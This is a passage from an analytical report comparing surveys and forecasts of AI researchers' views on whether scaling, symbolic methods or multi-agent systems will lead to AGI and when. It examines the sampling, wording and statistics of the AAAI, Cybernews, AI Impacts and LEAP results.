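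Russell also claimed that progress had slowed. Landymore quotes him as saying that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier. According to Live Science, some respondents cited the absence of GPT-5. OpenAI released it later in 2025, and it scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. In 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

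If Russell meant only bigger pre-training runs by "in the conventional sense", he may have been partly right, since later gains came increasingly from other methods. But a respondent who cited the plateau as a reason to doubt current approaches as a whole would have to reconsider. The survey is now almost two years old, and some of the evidence behind the answers no longer holds.

### Symbolic methods and neural networks

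Respondents were even more doubtful about relying on neural networks alone. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought them insufficient for AGI. It is slightly odd that this is higher than the 76% who doubted that scaling today's approaches would be enough. If those approaches are all neural networks, anyone who thinks neural networks are insufficient should also doubt that scaling them would be enough. Some respondents may have counted hybrids among current approaches, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which trains a neural network on problems that a symbolic program has generated and can solve olympiad geometry problems. Or different people may have answered the two questions.

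The question on symbolic methods asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. AAAI reports that 61.8% answered at least 50%, including 24.8% who answered at least 75%, while the other 38.2% answered 25% or less. Nobody seems to have answered between 25% and 50%, which suggests that people chose from a list in steps of 25 points. In that case, about 37% chose exactly 50%, which is the middle of the range and a natural choice for someone unsure. The majority for "at least half" depends on them, because only 24.8%, or about 65 people, chose a higher figure.

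What the percentage measures is also unclear. In an article that Scientific American republished from *Nature*, the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao described a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out how they relate. She said that a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, whereas the hybrid needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many. The symbolic part clearly helps a great deal, but there is no obvious way to decide whether the system is 10% or 60% symbolic, because the answer depends on whether one counts lines of code, computing power or contribution to the result.

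The mathematical proofs of 2026 raise the same problem. LLM agents wrote the steps and Lean, a symbolic system, checked them, so respondents who had answered "at least 50%" and those who had answered "25% or less" could both regard the projects as confirming their answer.

Human-level reasoning is also only one part of AGI, so the 61.8% is not the share of experts who expect AGI to be half symbolic. The respondents to these questions had a particular interest in reasoning, which 79% called relevant to their own research and 44.7% called very relevant.

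Their other answers show less attachment to traditional symbolic AI. Only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and a solver (a program that searches for answers that satisfy exact rules) to count as reasoning, and 37.4% required guaranteed correctness. The panel members who led this chapter took these low figures as a sign that researchers should do more to explain the value of formal methods. Many more respondents favoured combining learning and reasoning, with 76.9% rating their integration 6 or 7 out of 7.

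Respondents' doubts about scaling did not lead them to one favourite replacement. Many also wanted research on new neural network designs. For improving factual accuracy, 73% rated it important or very important, more than for any other remedy listed. For trustworthiness, 77% did.

Rossi prefers to combine methods. She told Brodsky that a language model might propose an answer and a symbolic component might check whether it makes logical sense. Brodsky writes for IBM, which employs Rossi and supports this kind of hybrid as a path to AGI. IBM therefore has a stake in the argument, as companies that sell LLMs have a stake in scaling.

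Two researchers disagree with her about symbolic methods. Sutton told *Nature*, in the article that quotes Mao, that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches (those that combine neural networks with symbolic AI) "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Although LeCun disagrees with the majority about symbolic AI, he agrees with it about scaling, and thinks that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs.

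### The multi-agent questions

Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the chapter on agents. It describes a field that flourished from the mid-1990s but found fewer uses than its founders had hoped. One use it did find is automated trading, where the programs that carry out most trades on the world's markets form a multi-agent system. The field did not achieve its original aim of robust, autonomous systems capable of complex coordination.

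The chapter contrasts two ways of bringing LLMs into this older work. Turning LLMs into autonomous agents ("agentifying" them) may add needless complexity and require a lot of computing power. Using LLMs as components of a multi-agent system may be a sustainable way to combine different methods.

In the survey, 51.5% of those who answered thought multi-agent LLM paradigms were essential for sustainable AI, and 42.33% disagreed that such paradigms introduce unnecessary complexity. As worded, both answers favour multi-agent systems, and one person could give both, but AAAI presents them as opposing sides of a debate: "while 51.5% believe ..., 42.33% disagree ...".

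The opponents would be the people who *agreed* that the complexity is unnecessary, but AAAI does not report how many there were. They made up at most 57.67%, a figure that may include people with no opinion. Perhaps the complexity question was about agentifying LLMs, and the summary conflates the two ideas. "Disagree" may also be a misprint for "agree".

Neither question mentions AGI. The word "sustainable" seems to refer to cost and the ease of combining methods. A researcher might favour several small models because they use less electricity, and still expect AGI to come from one very large model or never to arrive. The 51.5% is only about 86 people, or 18% of everyone who took the survey.

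The questions about uses have similar limits. Respondents saw potential in collaborative problem-solving (68.86%), distributed decision-making (54.49%) and simulations of social behaviour (41.32%). Distributed decision-making is the closest of these to a decentralised system as defined here, but a person could think it useful for running a fleet of delivery vans without expecting it to produce general intelligence. Respondents also mentioned obstacles, including a mismatch between an LLM's general knowledge and the needs of a particular system (about 60%), the difficulty of interpreting LLMs (59.28%) and security (50.90%).

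In written comments, some respondents asked for modular systems in which LLMs play a part but do not dominate. Others worried about computing costs and the lack of theoretical guarantees, and some wondered whether LLMs were essential or just a current trend. Among respondents who already used agents, LLMs were the most common technique, but only 29.34% named them, so many of them may never have worked with LLM agents. Respondents also answered before Kim and colleagues measured the coordination overhead in teams of agents, which might have made them more doubtful about multi-agent systems, and before teams of agents completed the proofs of 2026, which might have made them more hopeful.

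AAAI did not report how the people who doubted scaling answered the questions on agents, so the 76% and the 51.5% cannot be combined to estimate how many researchers expect AGI to come from many systems.

### Sampling error and self-selection

If AAAI had chosen its respondents at random, a standard formula would give the margin of error:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number who answered the question. About 95 in 100 random samples would produce a share within this margin of the true one. For the 76%, the margin is 3.8 percentage points if all 475 people answered, 5.4 if half of them did, and 6.8 if only 150 did. Even with only 150 answers, more than two-thirds of the community would have the same doubt about scaling. The multi-agent result is much less certain, because 51.5% of 167 answers has a margin of 7.6 points and the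 true share could easily be below half.

But AAAI did not choose its respondents at random, and the formula does not adjust for who chose to reply. Suppose people who doubt scaling were twice as likely to reply, with 10% of them answering and 5% of everyone else. For every 100 respondents, the 76 doubters would then represent 760 people and the 24 others would represent 480. The true share of doubters would be about 61%, which is 15 points lower and a difference far larger than the margin of error. Doubters would have to be more than three times as likely to reply for their true share to fall to 50%. A bias that large is possible but would be surprising, so most of the AAAI community probably did doubt scaling at the time of the survey. If doubters were instead less likely to reply, their true share would be above 76%.

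Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, which adds a second layer of self-selection. People who answered on a topic tended to work on it and to think it important. Of those who took the questions on embodied AI, 74% called it at least somewhat relevant to their research and 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. That chapter, led by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, warns readers to keep the bias in mind because only about a third of respondents took part. The chapter on reasoning reports that 55% of respondents answered its questions, but still draws conclusions about "the AAAI community". AI Impacts assigns questions at random in its surveys, according to its *FAQ*, so interest in a topic cannot affect who answers on it.

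Even a perfect survey of the AAAI community would leave out many of the engineers who build the largest models. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, a sample that is two-thirds academic will contain too few optimists. Company staff know the newest models more directly, but their jobs, and often the value of their shares, depend on those models. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off".

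AAAI did not break down its published percentages by employer, so readers cannot tell from them how far academics and company researchers disagreed. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces a video in which members of the panel discussed AGI again. Other organisations have since asked different groups similar questions. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

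## Other surveys of researchers, from 2012 to 2026

Several other teams have asked AI researchers how AGI will come about, or a similar question. Each team worded its question differently, and the number of answers ranges from about 24 to more than 4,000. Results can also take a long time to come out. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, when, as Portfolio points out, they were more than 18 months old.

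### A list of research approaches, 2012–13

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, years before the first LLMs. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses:

- 72 from people who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford (65% of those invited);
- 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (49%);
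- 29 from the 100 most-cited authors in AI (29%);
- 26 from the Greek association for AI (10%).

People at the AGI conferences gave 42% of the responses, and the most-cited authors gave only 17%. Most people at such conferences already believed that researchers should aim for general intelligence.

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a less demanding standard than the one AI Impacts later set. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it, and respondents could tick any number of 17 options. The percentages add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five.

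Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%). Somewhat fewer chose each of the three main ingredients of today's LLMs, which are artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). But the list had no option for combining the three, and at most 35.5% of respondents can have chosen all of them. Logic-based systems, which belong to symbolic AI, had 21.3%.

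About 23 people (13.6%) chose swarm intelligence, in which many simple units coordinate without a leader. It was the option closest to a decentralised system, but most of them probably ticked several other approaches too, so they were not necessarily predicting that a swarm would become generally intelligent. In 2012 the term also usually meant algorithms modelled on ants or flocks of birds, which have little in common with a network of LLM agents.

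Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the options. They put the question first partly so that people would think about what HLMI involves before estimating when it would arrive. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since 17.8% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" but only 4.1% answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Some people may have ticked the "no method" option carelessly or skipped the question about dates.

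Nearly a third of respondents (32.5%) thought that methods "currently completely unknown" might be among the most important, so many researchers were expecting a new idea well before the debate about LLMs. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant connection between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

### One dominant AI or many

Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton or Will There Be Many AGI* describes a poll that comes closer to asking whether there will be one system or many. Emerj, a research and publishing company, interviewed 32 AI researchers with PhDs. The interviews probably took place around 2019 or 2020, since the undated article describes the 5G rollout as current and includes a forecast period that begins in 2021.

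Emerj asked whether AI would unite or fragment as it develops, and why. Fragmentation meant an ecosystem of separate AIs, perhaps with competing goals, and unity meant a single intelligence directing all the others. About 58% expected fragmentation, 21% expected unity, and 21% answered "neither" or "both". These percentages match 14, 5 and 5 people out of 24, but don't match whole numbers of people out of 32. Other percentages in the article also fit 24, so eight people may not have given a usable answer. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 24 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

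The bigger problem is that the question was about what happens after machines have overtaken people, not how they get there. Most of the reasons respondents gave were political or economic. James Hughes thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one belonging to Google or Russia. Robin Hanson said that coordination is very hard and that civilisation would not learn it fast enough for AIs to coordinate globally. Both could be right even if every competing AI were a scaled-up LLM. Several companies already sell rival LLMs, so the market is fragmented in Emerj's sense.

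The "united" answer is also ambiguous, because it includes an intelligence that orchestrates many other AIs. One version of the patchwork described by Tomašev and colleagues would work this way, so a respondent who expected general ability to come from many agents under one orchestrator could have chosen this answer.

A few respondents gave technical reasons, which are more relevant to the route to AGI. Roger Schank argued that AI had always been about building specialised intelligences, because most of what a program needs to know about horse races would not help it run a business. This reason is weaker now that a single LLM can do a fair job of discussing both. András Kornai expected specialised programs to overtake people in many fields, while people remained unsurpassed as *general* intelligences. Roman Yampolskiy, by contrast, expected AIs to converge on the best algorithms and share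 their data, which would lead to one unified superintelligence.

Of these researchers, 58% expected a world with many AIs, and only some of them commented on what would make an AI general. The figure therefore does not measure how many expected AGI to come from a decentralised system.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents needed at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals from the previous three years. About 6,323 people were eligible, and 327 of them (5%) took part. Of those, 73% were academics and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans were overrepresented.

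One of the statements was that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed or weakly agreed.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree. The average guess was 47%. The 30-point difference between this guess and the percentage who actually agreed was the largest for any statement in the survey.

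The average guess is only approximate, because respondents chose from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and the researchers counted each band as its midpoint. Somebody who correctly chose 0–20% was therefore recorded as guessing 10%, but this can't explain such a large gap. It is much more plausible that NLP researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling than that the guesses were right and the sample was skewed because supporters of scaling had ignored the survey. For the true level of agreement to be 47%, people who disagreed would have to have been more than four times as likely to take part as people who agreed.

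Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the community thought. Large new models were getting a lot of attention at the time, and people who follow such discussions on Twitter may hear far more from enthusiasts than from doubters. People were also poor judges of how accurate their guesses were. Across all the statements, those who felt completely confident were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who felt only slightly confident.

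Claims about what "most researchers" think call for caution unless they come from a survey, even when a well-connected researcher makes them. Without a survey, they are beliefs about what other people believe, and in 2022 such beliefs were badly wrong about scaling. They may now be wrong in the other direction, since the press has repeated AAAI's 76% figure so often.

The 17% does not measure how many people expected scaling to produce AGI, because the statement did not mention AGI. Someone who thought scaling would solve nearly all the important problems in NLP, but not every one, should have disagreed with it. AGI only has to match people, who have not solved every problem in NLP either. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards AGI, so many respondents must have thought that scaling was useful but insufficient by itself.

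Respondents did not agree on what was missing. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, and 51% thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems. None of the survey's statements was about groups of AI systems.

### Inevitability and intelligence: two surveys from 2024

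O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, present what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team, based at University College London (UCL), wrote to 99,516 randomly selected people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

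Most of the questions were about risks, benefits and responsibility, but one was whether respondents agreed that AGI "is inevitable". In total, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team did not define AGI, because its meaning is disputed.

In a random sample of this size, the margin of error for the 51% would be only 1.5 points. But the figure is little help in judging the route to AGI, because people who agreed might have expected anything from a larger LLM becoming AGI by 2030 to a society of agents doing so in 2300. O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about which kind of system would become AGI.

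The neutral option also affected the result. If the UCL team had made everyone take a side, as Michael and colleagues did, agreement could have been anywhere between 51% and 76%, depending on how the quarter who chose neutral answered.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for dates and probabilities. They argue that surveys like those of AI Impacts treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. The objection is reasonable, but "AGI is inevitable" is also a prediction, and nobody can ever show that it was wrong because it has no deadline.

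A few months later, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked whether LLMs are intelligent. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they received 303 complete responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. They advertised the survey on social media and mailing lists, so they could not calculate a response rate. Most respondents were academics in Europe and North America.

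Only 29% agreed that current systems based on LLMs were intelligent, but about 40% agreed when asked about future systems "based on a similar technology". Strong disagreement fell from 31% to 16%, though Højer and colleagues point out that some respondents may have been reluctant to commit themselves about the future. The question about future systems is fairly close to one about scaling, although "similar technology" could also include better training methods or added memory.

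Respondents used their own idea of intelligence, which differed from AGI. More than 80% thought that generalisation, adaptability and reasoning were part of it, and over half thought that current systems lacked each of these. When Højer and colleagues asked which items on a list of living things and machines were intelligent, more people chose ants than chose current LLM systems, although ants could not pass any of the tests for AGI. A person might also refuse to call a machine intelligent even if it could do every office job. The 60% who doubted that future LLMs would be intelligent may therefore include people who expected them to become AGI in the economic sense.

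About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers thought current systems were intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. A survey with more students would have produced a noticeably higher figure than 29%. The 16.2% of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were also more likely to say it already existed. Their work may have convinced them, or they may have chosen it because they already believed this.

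### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, long after the other surveys. Playtech reports that all had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints (papers posted before peer review). Europeans made up 43.7% of the group, Asians 26.2% and North Americans 21.4%. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* explains how Cybernews found the researchers or how many it invited.

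The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. By that definition, 22.3% of respondents thought that AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

On the methods needed to reach AGI, respondents divided as follows:

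| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% | 54 |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% | 27 |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% | 20 |
| Other or no answer | 1.9% | 2 |

With 103 respondents, the 52.4% has a margin of error of about 9.6 points, by the same formula used for AAAI's results. If Cybernews had chosen people at random, the true share would probably be between 43% and 62%. The survey is therefore too small to establish that a majority of researchers expect AGI to need a breakthrough, even before allowing for self-selection.

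The answers aren't entirely consistent. If AGI already exists, current methods were enough to build it. Yet 23 people thought it existed and only 20 thought current methods were enough, so at least three gave some other answer about methods. They may have been unsure about both questions or thought the breakthrough had already happened.

Some respondents seem to have agreed with Hassabis that AGI is close even though today's methods fall short. Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought that it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have thought both. Most of them presumably expected the breakthrough to come quickly. Alliancy reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI far better than the best human experts in many fields. Some respondents must therefore have thought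 that today's methods could reach AGI but not superintelligence.

"Fundamental breakthrough" could mean almost anything people do not yet know how to do. Continual learning, a new type of network and a better way for agents to work together would all qualify, so the 52.4% may include people who expected AGI to come from groups of agents.

### Why 76% and 52.4% are not a trend

It is tempting to compare Cybernews's result with AAAI's and conclude that doubts about current methods fell from 76% to 52.4% in under two years. Adding the other surveys makes the decline look even smoother:

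| Survey | When people answered | What they judged | Share with doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 83% |
| AAAI | By March 2025 | Scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI | 76% |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024 – January 2025 | Future systems similar to LLMs will be intelligent | 60% |
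| Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |

However, AAAI's panel was at work when Højer and colleagues ran their survey, so both teams probably collected their answers at around the same time. The two results are 16 points apart, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. Differences in wording and choice of respondents can evidently produce a gap this large by themselves.

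The difference in wording between the AAAI and Cybernews questions could affect their results. A researcher might think that scaling alone will probably fail, but that a dozen modest improvements to memory, training and tools would be enough. That researcher would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question but would not tell Cybernews that a *fundamental breakthrough* was necessary. If many researchers hold this view, the Cybernews question would have produced a lower figure than AAAI's even if the same people had answered both on the same day.

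The choice of answers matters at least as much. AAAI reported the share who thought success unlikely or very unlikely. Cybernews let people say that current methods *might* be enough, and 26.2% did. Some of them would probably have chosen "unlikely" on AAAI's scale, because something that might happen can still be unlikely. The share with doubts would have been between 52.4%, if none of them had, and 78.6%, if all of them had. AAAI's 76% is within that range, so the two results are compatible with no change in opinion.

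More than half of the AAAI survey's respondents were also in North America, compared with about a fifth of Cybernews's. Cybernews gave its respondents a definition of AGI that more than a fifth of them thought AI had already met. Someone with a stricter idea of AGI would be more likely to think a breakthrough was still needed.

Chance in drawing the samples is a less convincing explanation for the 23.6-point difference. For two random samples of these sizes, the margin of error for the difference would be about 10 to 12 points, depending on how many people answered AAAI's question. This calculation does not show whether the difference comes from a change of opinion or a change of question.

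Opinion may well have shifted between the two surveys, because models improved enormously in that time and at least some researchers have probably become more optimistic about current methods. To measure the shift, AAAI would have to ask its community the original question again, with the same answer options.

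## Probability forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Several research groups ask experts when AGI will arrive instead of how. An expert's probability for a given date combines their views on every possible route into one number. Suppose two researchers each see a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. The first thinks scaling LLMs is 80% likely to be enough. She sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, so her total is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The second thinks scaling is only 20% likely to be enough, but he expects alternatives to arrive fairly soon. He sees a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 if scaling is enough and a 40% chance if it isn't, so his total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. A survey that asked only about dates would record the same answer for both.

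Very early dates are slightly more informative. Someone who is almost certain that AGI will arrive within two years probably thinks current methods are nearly sufficient, because two years is little time to invent a new method, test it and scale it up. A late date is harder to interpret, because the respondent may doubt scaling, expect a shortage of chips and electricity to slow scaling, or just have a strict definition of AGI.

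Some forecasters assume a route to AGI and work out a date from it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that AI agents good at programming would speed up AI research, which would produce better models and so better agents. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team judged in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it expected, and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Because that date depends on a particular mechanism, it implies something about the route, unlike the dates from most expert surveys.

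### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

For several years the best-known date came from AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 authors of AI papers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results, including 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can outdo human workers at every task. AI Impacts asked respondents to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, and to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Respondents could ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

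The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, those dates were 2029 and 2060. The 13-year shift in the 50% date was surprisingly large, because that date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains much of the change.

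AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's answers and then combined the curves. The 20 years between the 10% and 50% dates therefore reflect disagreement between respondents as well as each person's own uncertainty, so they don't measure how unsure a typical respondent was. If half the researchers had been certain of 2030 and the other half certain of 2070, the combined curve would still have been very wide.

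Policy reports often reuse results of this kind. RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations, for example, drew partly on expert surveys to give 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window for AGI, though they said it could come earlier. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Their window is a useful summary, but it is not independent of the surveys it draws on.

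### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more ambitious project in June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts five or six forecasting questions to the same people about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three rounds, or waves, in which 339 experts took part:

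- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 were professors;
- 76 people from the AI industry, of whom 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia;
- 68 economists;
- 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks.

The institute also asks about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

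The organisers chose experts they thought policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited authors, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and staff at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. They then expanded the lists to 4,013 names to find enough respondents. Of these people, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The response rate was lower among the industry names, at 57 out of 1,640 (about 3.5%).

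LEAP therefore has much the same problem with non-response as other surveys, but the organisers measured some of it. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about the dangers of AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, which hardly changed the main results. Weighting cannot remove the bias completely, because it assumes that the laboratory employees who answered think like those who did not.

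The panel's other advantage is the effort participants put into their forecasts. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one, compared with 90 minutes for superforecasters. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and accurate forecasts can win prizes. The prizes use a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe.

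The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also distinguish a change of opinion from a change of respondents, which is not possible with the AAAI and Cybernews results. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies from 1 to 10, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point.

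### The AGI forecasts of spring 2026

The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than about 90% of colleagues), by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
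- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it did, they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

The heading in the institute's summary reads "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. A 50% chance of arriving by 2050 *if* AGI arrives this century is only about a 40% chance overall:

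| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The right-hand column is approximate because the median probability and the median year probably come from different experts.

The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the AI Impacts date only by coincidence, because only the superforecasters' date assumes that AGI arrives this century. HLMI also includes physical work, which LEAP's definition excludes. LEAP's experts gave later dates although their target was easier, perhaps because LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, or because its definition requires a product on sale and not just feasibility. A good record in geopolitics does not guarantee accuracy about AI. Todd (2026), in *AI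 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts had.

Respondents had to predict what other experts would believe as well as when AGI would arrive, because the question was whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. Somebody who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks that colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2040. The panel may not exist by then, and most of the people who forecast 2065 can never receive a prize for accuracy. Questions settled by the panel's own opinion have caused confusion before. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers discussed an error in how the institute had presented one of these questions, and the institute revised both the post and the report.

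A single LLM product could meet LEAP's definition more easily than the patchwork of agents from many firms that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, which might do the same work without anyone selling it as one system. The definition also limits cost, and Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents can need several times as many tokens as a single agent. A respondent who expects AGI to come from a large network could therefore reasonably give a later date under LEAP's definition than under one with no conditions on price or ownership.

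### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

LEAP respondents estimate most quantities as a set of percentiles. The 25th percentile is the value that a respondent thinks the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and the 75th is the value they think it has a 75% chance of falling below. A large gap between the two means that the respondent is unsure. Experts disagree if their 50th percentiles are far apart.

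Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard result in statistics:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose one expert expects AGI around 2040 and another around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two averages are each 10 years from their midpoint, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, split equally between the experts' uncertainty and their disagreement.

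Across all the suitable questions in the first three waves, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, experts forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert's middle estimate was 18%, and the typical range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was 9% to 28%. The middle estimates varied about as much from expert to expert, with a quarter at or below 9% and a quarter at or above 30%. A minister who consulted one of these experts would hear about that person's uncertainty but could easily miss the disagreement between experts.

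On the same subject, disagreement also accounted for more of the variation in forecasts for later years, rising from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. The share may be even higher for AGI forecasts, which extend over decades, but the pattern may not continue unchanged over that period.

The quartiles of the AGI forecast, 2039 and 2065, are the median years that experts gave for a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI, assuming it arrives this century. They are 26 years apart, so a typical expert is very unsure of the timing even under that assumption. The quartiles can't be used to estimate how much experts disagree or how many expect AGI within a few years. One panelist might give a range of 2029 to 2033 and another 2060 to 2090, and the medians could still be 2039 and 2065.

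On other questions, differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant in the first three waves. This is mild evidence that academics and company researchers do not have completely different expectations, though too few people from the leading laboratories took part to settle this. Leaders of those laboratories had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel expected. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, concludes that every group had moved its estimates earlier but that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

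### Questions that come closer to the route

In the spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This is probably its most relevant question to the panel about scaling and its alternatives. However, the institute's summary mentions the question but not the answers, so it does not show how many panelists based their forecasts for the 2050 date on more computing power, a new type of model or groups of agents.

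Even a full list of answers would need careful reading. An expert who named more computing power as the main enabler of AGI and the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle would be neither a believer in pure scaling nor an opponent of LLMs. Someone who named better coordination between agents might mean that it would help, or that AGI could not arrive without it.

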